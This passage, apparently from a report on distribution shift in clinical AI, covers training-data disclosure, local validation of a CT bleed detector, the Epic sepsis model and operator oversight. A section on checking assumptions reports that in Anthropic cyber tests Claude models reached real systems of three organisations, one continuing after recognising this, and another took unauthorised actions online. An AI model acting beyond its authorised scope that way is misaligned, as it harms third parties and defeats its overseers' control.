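The questions in the table suit a tool that learned one task from one kind of data. A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, learns from an enormous collection of mixed data and can do many tasks. Suppose the rural department also uses such a model to draft letters to the hospitals that take over its patients. The doctor will probably never find out whether the model learned from letters like hers.

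Wan and colleagues scored each company's main model as of May 2025. Twelve of their 100 indicators concern how the company acquired its data. Five more concern the data's properties: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subject areas, whether any outsider has access, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to rebuild the collection. The table shows the share of these indicators that each company satisfied.

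| Company | Acquiring the data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

The second column matters more to an operator, and eight of the 13 companies scored zero there. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned their single point for disclosing the size of the data, which does not help the doctor with her letters. At most two companies, IBM and Writer, disclosed the mix of subject areas. AI21 Labs explained in detail how it obtained its data but disclosed none of the five properties. Even IBM's full marks do not mean its account is complete, because the index requires only the five largest sources of each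 type.

These models have since been superseded, but the December 2025 edition is still the latest, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its figures in October 2026. The average total score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, but part of the fall may reflect a harder test, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and made others stricter. The secrecy about data dates back to at least 2023, when IEEE Spectrum's *Top AI Shops Fail Transparency Test* reported that OpenAI had decided to withhold how it constructed the data set for GPT-4.

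Wan and colleagues attribute the secrecy partly to copyright lawsuits, which make it risky to name sources. They also see it as a choice, since IBM met every indicator on data while others met none. The comparison is a little unfair to companies such as OpenAI and Google, because IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may value disclosure more than the general public does.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, on a template from the European Commission. Unlike Article 13, it already applies. It has covered new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed the five summaries they could find by March 2026. Four passed,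 including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and for Apertus, a Swiss open model, while Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. The Commission gained the power to enforce Article 53 five months later, on 2 August 2026, so the count may have changed since.

A passing grade is also of limited use to an operator. Blankvoort and colleagues want the summaries to help copyright holders, privacy authorities and researchers find out whether particular material went into the model. The doctor needs to know whether the model saw enough cases like hers to handle them well, and she can learn little about that from a list of websites and data sets.

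California's law on training data has a similar weakness. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI for public use to post a "high-level summary" of their data. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the twelve required items, which include the sources or owners, the number and types of data points, the labels, and the period of collection. None covers equipment, places, or results on separate kinds of cases. The statute also does not define how much detail a high-level summary needs, and companies have an incentive to keep the summary vague because they regard their choice of data as a trade secret.

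Even if developers disclosed all their training data, there would be too much for anyone to read. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 76,000 years to read a training set of ten trillion words. Developers use software to sort such collections and may not know very well what is in them. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined ten of the largest developers and found that many did not sufficiently understand whether their data contained personal information, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. A developer that doesn't know whether its data contains personal information is unlikely to know how many transfer letters from small hospitals it includes.

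The doctor can still make a rough guess. Wan and colleagues note that almost all of these models are trained on publicly available data, so material common on the public web, such as general descriptions of head injuries, is likely to be well represented. Her department's abbreviations and letter layout are probably rare, because hospitals do not publish their correspondence. The guess is weak, since developers also use licensed, purpose-made and synthetic data, and only IBM disclosed its licensed sources, but it gives her a reason to check the abbreviations first.

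### Test results in place of documents

When buyers cannot see how a company trained a model, they judge it by how it performs. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, describes how this makes tests during installation and monitoring afterwards more important. Published test results are a poor substitute for an account of the training data. Twelve of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues graded published results on their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. If a question was in the training data, the model may answer it from something like memory, and the score then overstates how well the model would do on a new question.

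A test on the hospital's own cases avoids much of this. If the letters have never left the building, the model cannot have learned from them. The test also captures every difference between the training data and the department, including those nobody thought to ask about. It is better than any datasheet in this respect, because the doctor wants to know how well the system works for her patients, and the training data are only indirect evidence of that.

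But a test can easily miss rare failures. If a model drafts 300 letters without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent. This follows from the usual rule of thumb that after n cases without an error, the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval is about 3/n. A department that sent 1,000 letters a year could then make up to ten serious errors in that time, even though the test found none. A larger test would reduce the problem Holland Michel describes but not remove it.

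A result also holds only for the version of the model that the hospital tested. All 13 companies publish a log of changes, but Wan and colleagues found that six of them, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclose no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. A customer of those companies may have trouble telling whether today's model is the one it tested last month.

A test also doesn't show why a tool does well or badly. Suppose the CT tool does well on 300 scans from the rural department's present machine, and the hospital then buys a different one. The doctor can no longer use the old result to predict how well the tool will work. If she knew which scanners the training data came from, she could at least judge, before scanning any patients, whether the new machine was likely to bring the tool closer to its training conditions or further from them.

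## Checking the place of use before the system is switched on

A hospital can find many mismatches before any patient depends on an AI system. Comparing its own conditions with the training conditions shows where trouble is likely, and testing the system on its own cases shows how much trouble there is. For the CT tool, the procedure would be:

1. Describe the department in the same terms as the training data.
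2. Mark every difference.
3. Decide which differences could affect the tool's output.
4. Test the tool on local scans.
5. Set the conditions under which doctors may use it.
6. Repeat the check after any relevant change.

The emergency doctor can't do all this alone between patients. She needs help from a radiologist, the technician who looks after the scanner, and someone who knows a little statistics.

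### Describing the department

The description should come from records where possible. Suppose the department guessed that 5 percent of its scans show bleeding, but last year's reports record bleeding in 58 of 2,920 scans, or 2 percent. This correction halves the share of the tool's alarms expected to be real.

The description should also cover how the scans come about. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, argues that a distribution shift is only a symptom of changes in how people create, collect and select data. He suggests asking whom a task serves, when, where and why people do it, and whether anyone intervenes in a way that alters the data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, mention a case where the last question matters. Doctors treat a collapsed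 lung with a chest tube, and in one large collection of X-rays, images of the condition often show the tube. A model could learn to detect the tube and would then miss untreated patients in an emergency department, a problem that a list of scanners and patient ages would not reveal.

Someone also has to check that the description is true. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in July 2026 that it had failed to do this for some of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which models had to find hidden information in a simulated network. Anthropic's staff and an outside partner assumed that the models could not reach the internet, and the instructions told the models so. The models did have internet access, because the two companies had misunderstood each other. In six test runs, models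 gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), two of the organisations did not know about the activity until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic says a careful check of every route to the internet before the tests began was one measure that could have prevented the incidents or exposed the problem sooner.

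Such a check would not have dealt with the models' behaviour. One model continued after recognising that it had reached a real system. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). In a later assessment, it wrote that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment "of this severity". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a British test in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions online, although the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

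A hospital also makes assumptions about connections. The rural department's technician could test these by sending a dummy scan through the whole chain and checking that it reaches the tool, that the result appears under the right patient's name, and that no data leave the building unexpectedly.

### Finding the differences

Some differences are not recorded in any document, and people find them only by looking at the images. At Mount Sinai, one of the hospitals that Zech and colleagues studied, the emergency department and the wards used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers. The archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours, so air looked white. A model identified the correct department for all 6,254 test images, but the researchers noticed the inverted colours only after going through images by hand.

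In *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) measured how well people find such differences. Sixty participants compared a training set of 5,000 photographs of faces with a newer set, in which some faces had features that the training set lacked. These were glasses, smiles and neckties in one task, and hats and facial hair in the other. Software picked out unusual new photographs and showed them beside similar ones from the training set. Participants had 10 to 20 minutes for each task and could name up to five differences.

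Of 60 people, 58 noticed the hats, but only 15 noticed the facial hair and 9 the neckties. With the best of four display versions, people found on average 53 percent of the differences in one task and 70 percent in the other. They also reported differences that did not exist, on average 0.5 to 1.8 per person per task, depending on the display.

The rural department's job is harder than the tasks Olson and colleagues gave their participants. Everybody knows what a necktie looks like, and both tasks contained differences to find. The participants could also see the training images. The CT company will not release its own, although it might agree to supply a few dozen samples or run the comparison itself. Having several people look would help. With the best display, 4 of 15 people found the neckties, so if three such people had searched independently, there would have been about a 61 percent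 chance of at least one finding them.

Inspecting the images cannot reveal a pure concept shift, however many people inspect them, because the images stay the same and only the correct answers change. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a system's underlying behaviour can change while the data still look normal. Distribution-shift detectors did much worse on such cases. To find a concept shift, the department has to compare definitions with the company, or label some local scans by its own definition and see where the tool disagrees.

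### A model with a different definition of sepsis

US hospitals had this kind of problem with a model for predicting sepsis, a severe and often fatal reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which comes from the software company Epic and calculates a risk score from each patient's record every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The test measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan result was 0.63.

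Wong, Otles and colleagues found that, with alerts set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18 percent of the total. It caught 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and missed 1,709, so only 12 percent of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives researcher Karandeep Singh's explanation for the tool's lower accuracy. Epic had used billing records to decide which patients had sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised, whereas hospitals want alerts for cases that clinicians have not yet recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

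Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. The patients also differed, so the comparison does not show how much of the drop came from each difference. But a hospital could have found the difference in definitions before running the model on any patients by asking Epic how it had labelled its cases.

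Hospitals could not safely rely on each other's results either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the same model produced AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

### Deciding which differences matter

A difference that would not affect a radiologist's reading, such as a marker in the corner of an image, may still affect a model's. Zech and colleagues studied this with 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. A model trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

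Even the combined AUC of 0.931 was misleading. The model's AUC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays and 0.733 on NIH's. The combined figure was higher because 34 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia and only 1 percent of NIH's did, so a model could predict pneumonia fairly well by recognising the hospital. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate model identified the hospital in more than 99.9 percent of the images from these two places, partly from metal markers that technicians put on patients.

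To find out whether models exploit such cues, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5 percent of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the resulting model had an AUC of 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, the model had an AUC of 0.899 at those hospitals but only 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the second model's drop is much too large to be chance. A buyer in Indiana who compared the two models by their results at the original hospitals would have chosen the one that performed worse in Indiana.

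The CT company tested its tool on each city hospital separately, which protects the buyer from a flattering combined figure. It can't show how the tool will do at a fourth hospital with an older scanner. The department's list might look like this:

| Difference | Possible effect | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Old scanner with thick slices | The tool misses small bleeds or takes noise for blood | Test on scans from this machine |
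| 2 percent of scans show bleeding, compared with 20 percent | Most alarms are false even if the tool works as before | Calculate |
| Old bleeding matters | The tool clears scans that the department wants flagged | Compare definitions, and include old bleeds in the test |
| Children, blurred scans, metal implants | Unknown, because the company excluded them | Test each group separately, or do not use the tool for it |

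A difference between the place of use and the training conditions is a reason to test the tool, but it does not prove that the tool will fail. In *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, Madala and Do point out that a model can produce correct outputs in situations its engineers did not know about, because developers train it to generalise.

### Calculating what an alarm will mean

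The department can work out the effect of a different prevalence without running the tool. It needs the tool's sensitivity, which is the share of scans with bleeding that the tool flags, and its specificity, the share of scans without bleeding that it clears. Then:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose the tool flags 90 percent of scans that show bleeding and correctly leaves 90 percent of the others unflagged, and the company states in its brochure that 90 percent of alarms are right. This is true if half of the scans in the company's test set showed bleeding, since 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. In the rural department, where 2 percent of scans show bleeding, the result is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098), or about 15.5 percent. Over a year of 2,920 scans, the doctors would see about 339 alarms, of which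 53 would be real. They should know this in advance, or they may conclude after a few weeks that the tool is broken.

In the X-ray study, Zech and colleagues set the model trained at Mount Sinai to catch 95 percent of pneumonia cases at each hospital. At Mount Sinai, 48 percent of its alarms were right, compared with 1.4 percent at NIH. If only the prevalence had changed, the formula would give about 2 percent at NIH. Most of the fall therefore came from the difference in prevalence, and the rest came from the model being less accurate at NIH.

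The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, but they may not be. People who come in after minor falls may have smaller bleeds than the badly injured patients in the city, and small bleeds are easier to miss.

### Testing on local scans

The department therefore has to measure the tool's accuracy itself. Suppose it runs the tool on 100 consecutive scans from its archive and 82 of the answers are right. The true accuracy on such scans could be somewhat higher or lower, because another 100 scans would have given a different result. The 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

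(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is 0.82, n is 100 and z is 1.96. It runs from about 73 to 88 percent, so the claimed 90 percent lies outside it. The lower prevalence cannot explain the shortfall. A tool with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity is right on 90 percent of scans however many of them show bleeding. The likelier causes are the scanner, the patients or the definition of a bleed.

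The test gives almost no information about missed bleeds, the errors that matter most. If 2 percent of scans show a bleed, 100 scans will contain about two, and there is a 13 percent chance that they contain none. If there are two and the tool flags both, the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 34 to 100 percent. A program that always answered "no bleeding" would get about 98 of the 100 scans right and would look more accurate than the real tool.

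Collecting 50 bleeds from consecutive scans would take about 2,500 scans, or ten months. It is quicker to sample scans with and without bleeding separately. The department takes all 58 scans with bleeding from last year, including the small and the old bleeds, and adds 200 of that year's scans without bleeding, chosen at random. If the tool flags 50 of the 58 and clears 164 of the 200, its sensitivity is about 86 percent, with an interval from 75 to 93, and its specificity is 82 percent, with an interval from 76 to 87. Using three years of scans would narrow the sensitivity interval to between 80 and 91 percent if the tool flagged the same proportion of bleeds, 150 of 174. A neighbouring hospital with the same scanner could also contribute cases.

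In this sample, 50 of the tool's 86 alarms are right, or 58 percent. That figure doesn't apply to daily work, because the department chose how many bleeds to include. The department has to recalculate it from the measured sensitivity and specificity and the real prevalence of 2 percent, which gives about 9 percent of alarms being right.

The archive also contains mistakes. If everyone missed a bleed last year, the scan is filed as showing no bleeding, and the tool's correct alarm counts as an error. Two radiologists should therefore reread the whole sample, using the department's own definition and without seeing the tool's answers. Rereading only the scans where the tool disagreed with the archive would miss those where both were wrong, making the tool look more accurate than it is.

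Setting an alarm threshold also requires local results. Epic has released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust with their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. It did better than the first version at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the threshold at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Michigan would miss more cases if it used Emory's threshold, and Emory would get more false alarms if it used Michigan's.

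The exclusions affect what these figures mean. Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because the model gives no usable score in that hour if a patient's blood count is missing. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60 percent of the remaining cases means catching about 42 percent of all cases.

The department could also run the tool for a few months without showing anyone its answers, and compare them with the final diagnoses. The four health systems did something similar with Epic's old version, which kept calculating scores in the background after the new one took over the alerts. This kind of run exposes faults in the connections that a test on archived scans would miss, and it puts no patient at risk.

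### Groups hidden by the average

A good local average can hide the tool's poor performance on one group of patients. If 30 of 300 test scans show metal implants, and the tool is right on 60 percent of those and 93 percent of the rest, its overall accuracy is still about 90 percent.

Jarvis reports in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) trained thousands of models on data from one setting and applied them to data from another. They then looked for cases in the second setting that the best models from the first got wrong. The model that was best on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of the new data. For example, chest X-ray models with better overall results did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or with disease of the membrane around the lungs.

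These percentages come from a deliberate search for bad cases, so they show that large groups of this kind can exist, not that a typical hospital will have one. A model that ranks worst of many for a group may also still be right most of the time. Still, the finding means that buyers can't assume the system with the best average performance will be the best for everyone.

The rural department can't repeat a search that needs thousands of models, but it can choose a few groups before the test, such as children, patients with implants and people over 80, and report the results for each. Each group will have few scans. If the tool is right on 8 of 10 scans of children, the Wilson interval runs from 49 to 94 percent, which is too wide to justify using the tool on children. The department should also keep the list of groups short, because with more groups, it is more likely that at least one will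 look bad by chance.

### Setting the conditions of use

The department should decide what result would be good enough before it sees any results, because people who have already bought a tool will be tempted to accept any result. It might require the lower end of the interval for sensitivity to be at least 80 percent. The tool would then fail on the sample of 58 bleeds and just pass on the sample of 174, although its hit rate was the same in both. The right minimum depends on what would happen without the tool. A tool with 80 percent sensitivity may help at night, when the only other reader is a tired emergency doctor, but it would add little if a radiologist read every scan within minutes.

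The hospital then writes its own conditions, usually narrower than the company's operational design domain. For the CT tool they could read: "The tool is for adults only, on the current scanner with its current software. It is not for patients with metal implants or for blurred scans. It does not check for old bleeding, so a clear result does not rule that out." Some systems can also warn the doctor automatically about an unfamiliar scan, but she should be able to recognize obvious exclusions, such as a patient who is a child, without a warning.

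### Repeating the check

The conditions hold only while the department stays as it was during the test. A new scanner, an update to the tool or the scanner, a new nursing home nearby or a change in what counts as a bleed should each trigger another check. Some changes happen unannounced, so the department should also repeat the check at fixed intervals.

Results can differ even within one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for recognising COVID-19 on chest X-rays that had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The second collection ran almost a year longer, so the disease or its treatment may have changed. But the two periods overlapped for most of the first year, and the researchers also examined whether their division of the first set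 into training and test cases could explain the gap. A fall in accuracy is a reason to investigate, but the collection dates alone do not identify the cause.

Madala and Do note that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, recommends feedback loops to track unknown conditions as they are discovered. The hospital equivalent is a log in which doctors record each surprising error along with the patient, the scanner and the software version. The next test can then include more scans like those that led to errors.

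The department can keep its 258 test scans and run them again after every update to the tool. This takes an afternoon and shows whether the new version misses bleeds that the old one found. The stored scans can't show how the tool performs on a new scanner, because they all come from the old one. The department needs fresh scans for that, and at eight a day it will again take about ten months to collect 50 bleeds. In the meantime it can borrow cases from a hospital that already has the same machine, or let the tool run silently. If it does neither, its doctors will be using the tool without knowing its sensitivity on the new scanner.

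## Recognising unfamiliar cases while the system runs

The checks before a system goes into use give the rural doctor a list of scans to be wary of, such as those of children or patients with metal implants. On shift, she has to recognise these scans as they arrive, along with unfamiliar ones that nobody thought to list. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how well people do this kind of job. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for errors in an AI system's output, and the theory also fits the search for out-of-distribution cases.

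### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose the doctor can intervene by sending a scan to a radiologist in the city for a second reading. Each scan then has one of four outcomes.

| | She intervenes | She does not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution scan | Hit | Miss |
| Ordinary scan | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Two things determine how often each outcome occurs. Sensitivity is how well she can tell the two kinds of scan apart, and the threshold is how much evidence she wants before she intervenes. (Langer and colleagues use the term "response bias" for a person's tendency to report an error, given the evidence.) Out-of-distribution scans look stranger to her on average, but some ordinary scans look stranger than some unfamiliar ones. If her impressions of both kinds follow bell curves of the same width, sensitivity is the distance between the two averages in standard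 deviations. It is written d′, pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Someone who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates and therefore a d′ of 0.

For example, a doctor who intervenes on 70 percent of unfamiliar scans and 10 percent of ordinary ones has a d′ of 0.52 + 1.28, or 1.8. If a bad miss makes her warier, and she starts intervening on 90 percent of unfamiliar scans and 30 percent of ordinary ones, her d′ is still 1.8, because she has lowered her threshold without getting better at telling the scans apart. If 1 percent of the department's 2,920 scans a year are unfamiliar, she catches about six more of them but also causes 578 more unnecessary second readings.

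Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the errors cost. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, she should intervene only when her impression is at least this many times as likely to come from an unfamiliar scan as from an ordinary one:

(share of ordinary scans ÷ share of unfamiliar scans) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If 1 percent of scans are unfamiliar and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for intervening is 99 × 0.1, or 9.9. A doctor with a d′ of 1.8 using this threshold would catch only a little over a third of the unfamiliar scans, so an operator who misses most rare cases is not necessarily careless. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the same doctor should intervene much more readily, catching about 82 percent.

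In practice, d′ can be low. In the crowd-counting experiment by Suresh and colleagues, people rejected about 35 percent of the wrong recommendations and 10 percent of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.9. Someone with that sensitivity who saw a right and a wrong recommendation side by side would pick out the wrong one about 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The estimate is rough because it pools people with very different abilities.

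That experiment measured how well people detect errors. Detecting unfamiliar cases is a related but different task, because the CT tool may read an unfamiliar scan correctly and an ordinary one wrongly. Someone also has to decide how unusual a scan must be to count as unfamiliar. Langer and colleagues describe a similar problem with unfair outputs, which people can count only after choosing a standard of fairness.

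### Do people rely less on a system in unfamiliar cases?

An attentive operator should rely less on a system where it is less accurate. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied reliance under covariate shift and found the opposite. As Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, summarise the result, people relied on the model more for out-of-distribution cases, even though it performed worse on them. (This was also the experiment in which a short lesson about such differences reduced reliance on wrong advice.)

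Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) got mixed results in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. They ran large randomised experiments with three data sets. Participants predicted whether a defendant would offend again in two of them, and guessed a person's profession from a short biography in the third. The researchers created unfamiliar cases by leaving some kinds of people out of the training data. For example, a model could be trained only on older defendants and then make predictions about younger ones.

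In both recidivism data sets, people agreed with the AI less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, but with the biographies they agreed with it more often on unfamiliar cases.

People can agree with an AI less often on unfamiliar cases partly because the AI is right less often. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions without seeing the AI's answers and gets 65 percent right. If the AI gets 75 percent right and their errors are independent, they will agree on 57.5 percent of questions. If the AI's accuracy falls to 60 percent on unfamiliar cases, they will agree on 53 percent, even though the person has noticed nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore also looked only at the AI's wrong predictions. In the recidivism task, people agreed with these less often when the case was unfamiliar, which the AI's lower accuracy does not explain. But this doesn't prove that they recognised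 the cases as unfamiliar. The AI's errors may have been easier to see on unfamiliar defendants because its errors on familiar ones involved people whose records would mislead anyone.

The conflict between the experiments might also come from how sure people were of their own answers. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Participants answered, saw the model's answer and then gave a final one. The first 20 of 30 questions were ones on which people tend to feel confident, and the model gave the popular answer to 40, 70 or 100 percent of them, depending on the group. Nobody learned which answers were right. On the last ten questions, participants' reliance on the model depended on how often it had agreed with them earlier. In a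 second experiment, participants learned how accurate the model had been on the first 20 questions, and its accuracy then affected their reliance much more than its agreement with them did.

If people generally judge a model in this way, they will become suspicious when it contradicts something they feel sure about. When an unfamiliar case is also hard for people, they have no firm opinion for the model to contradict, so they may rely on it just when it is weakest. This would fit Chiang and Yin's result. It might also fit the biographies, since Liu and colleagues suggest that people have stronger intuitions about professions, which could make them more willing to disagree with the AI on familiar cases. This explanation is speculative, because Lu and Yin did not test a distribution shift. The experiments also differed in their tasks and in how the researchers made cases unfamiliar. Most people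 can easily see that a defendant is young and have an opinion about what that means, but a change in image noise may mean nothing to them.

The rural doctor often gets no feedback for days, so she is in much the same position as the people in Lu and Yin's first experiment. She will notice if the tool misses an obvious bleed. But if a scan is too blurred for her to read, she has nothing to compare the tool's answer with, and the tool may never have been trained on blurred scans.

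Even an operator's confident disagreement with an AI system does not show that the system is wrong. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which describes a simulation with safe and unsafe AI recommendations, points out that developers want some systems to improve on current practice, so these systems will sometimes recommend something most clinicians would not do. The clinician then has to work out, possibly without any explanation, whether the advice is better than her own plan or harmful.

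Liu and colleagues' results give some support to keeping a person involved. On familiar cases, people with AI help tended to do worse than the AI alone in every task. On unfamiliar recidivism cases, they occasionally did better than the AI, though only by a little. Liu and colleagues also tried an interactive display that let people change the details of a case and see how the prediction changed. People who used it for the recidivism predictions were more likely to find the AI's help useful, but did not perform better. They tended to fixate on age and race, and made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI.

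### The same correction for every case

The experiments so far mostly asked operators to choose between answers. When a system predicts a number, the sizes of an operator's corrections show whether she treats unfamiliar cases differently. Suppose a second tool estimates the volume of a bleed and overestimates it by 2 millilitres on ordinary scans and by 12 on scans from an old machine. A doctor who has seen both kinds of error might subtract 7 millilitres every time. Her answer would then be 5 millilitres too low on ordinary scans and 5 too high on scans from the old machine.

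*Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, reports an online experiment in which participants corrected an algorithm's predictions. Those who saw a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases did not vary their corrections enough between the two kinds. Their answers were on average 143 to 176 percent further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind. People could therefore learn a suitable correction when all the cases were alike, but had trouble switching between two corrections.

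A second experiment added a warning when a case had values unlike those in the training data, and an "endorsement" when its values were typical. The warning alone brought people 35 percent closer to the best prediction, the endorsement alone 28 percent and both together 49 percent. If mixing the two kinds of case did as much harm in the second experiment as in the first, people who saw both messages would still be 24 to 41 percent further from the best prediction than those who saw only one kind of case. A third experiment found that the messages also helped when some cases were only slightly outside the range of the training data.

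The endorsement is interesting because most warning systems show nothing when a case is ordinary, so an operator can't tell whether the case is familiar or was never checked. But the experiment used cases described by listed values, which a computer can easily compare with the ranges in the training data. The pixels of a CT scan have no such simple range.

### Nurses with misleading predictions

A wrong prediction can also change how a person sees the rest of the evidence. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested this in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, using tools that help nurses recognise patients about to need emergency care. They describe the experiment in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past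 intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with annotations that highlighted relevant vital signs, or with both.

Participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well people distinguished emergencies from other patients without AI. If they normally rated emergencies four points higher, for example, a fall of 100 percent would be four points, enough to give an emergency the same rating as a stable patient. Annotations shown alone had a similar but weaker effect than predictions, and they made little difference when people also saw a prediction.

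The harm from the most misleading predictions was nearly twice the benefit from the most correct ones. If these were the only two kinds, correct predictions would have to outnumber misleading ones by almost two to one for the tool to do as much good as harm. A tool could easily meet that condition at the hospital where its developers tested it but fail to meet it after a distribution shift.

Participants who saw the algorithm's predictions followed misleading ones even for patients whom participants without AI judged easily. Morey and colleagues' further analyses suggest that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, and that they were neither being lazy nor deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. The researchers think the prediction changed how people assessed the patient. In terms of signal detection, it would have changed the evidence itself as well as the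 decision threshold. This is a reason for the rural doctor to read a scan before she looks at the tool's output, although the experiment did not test that order.

Nearly all the participants were students, and they read old cases on a screen instead of caring for patients. The study also shows how people respond to misleading predictions in general, not specifically to those about out-of-distribution cases. But an operator who fails to recognise an unfamiliar case will probably face a misleading prediction too. In Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, Morey says that since no algorithm is perfect, the people and the AI together must be able to cope when the AI performs badly.

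### How automatic warnings work

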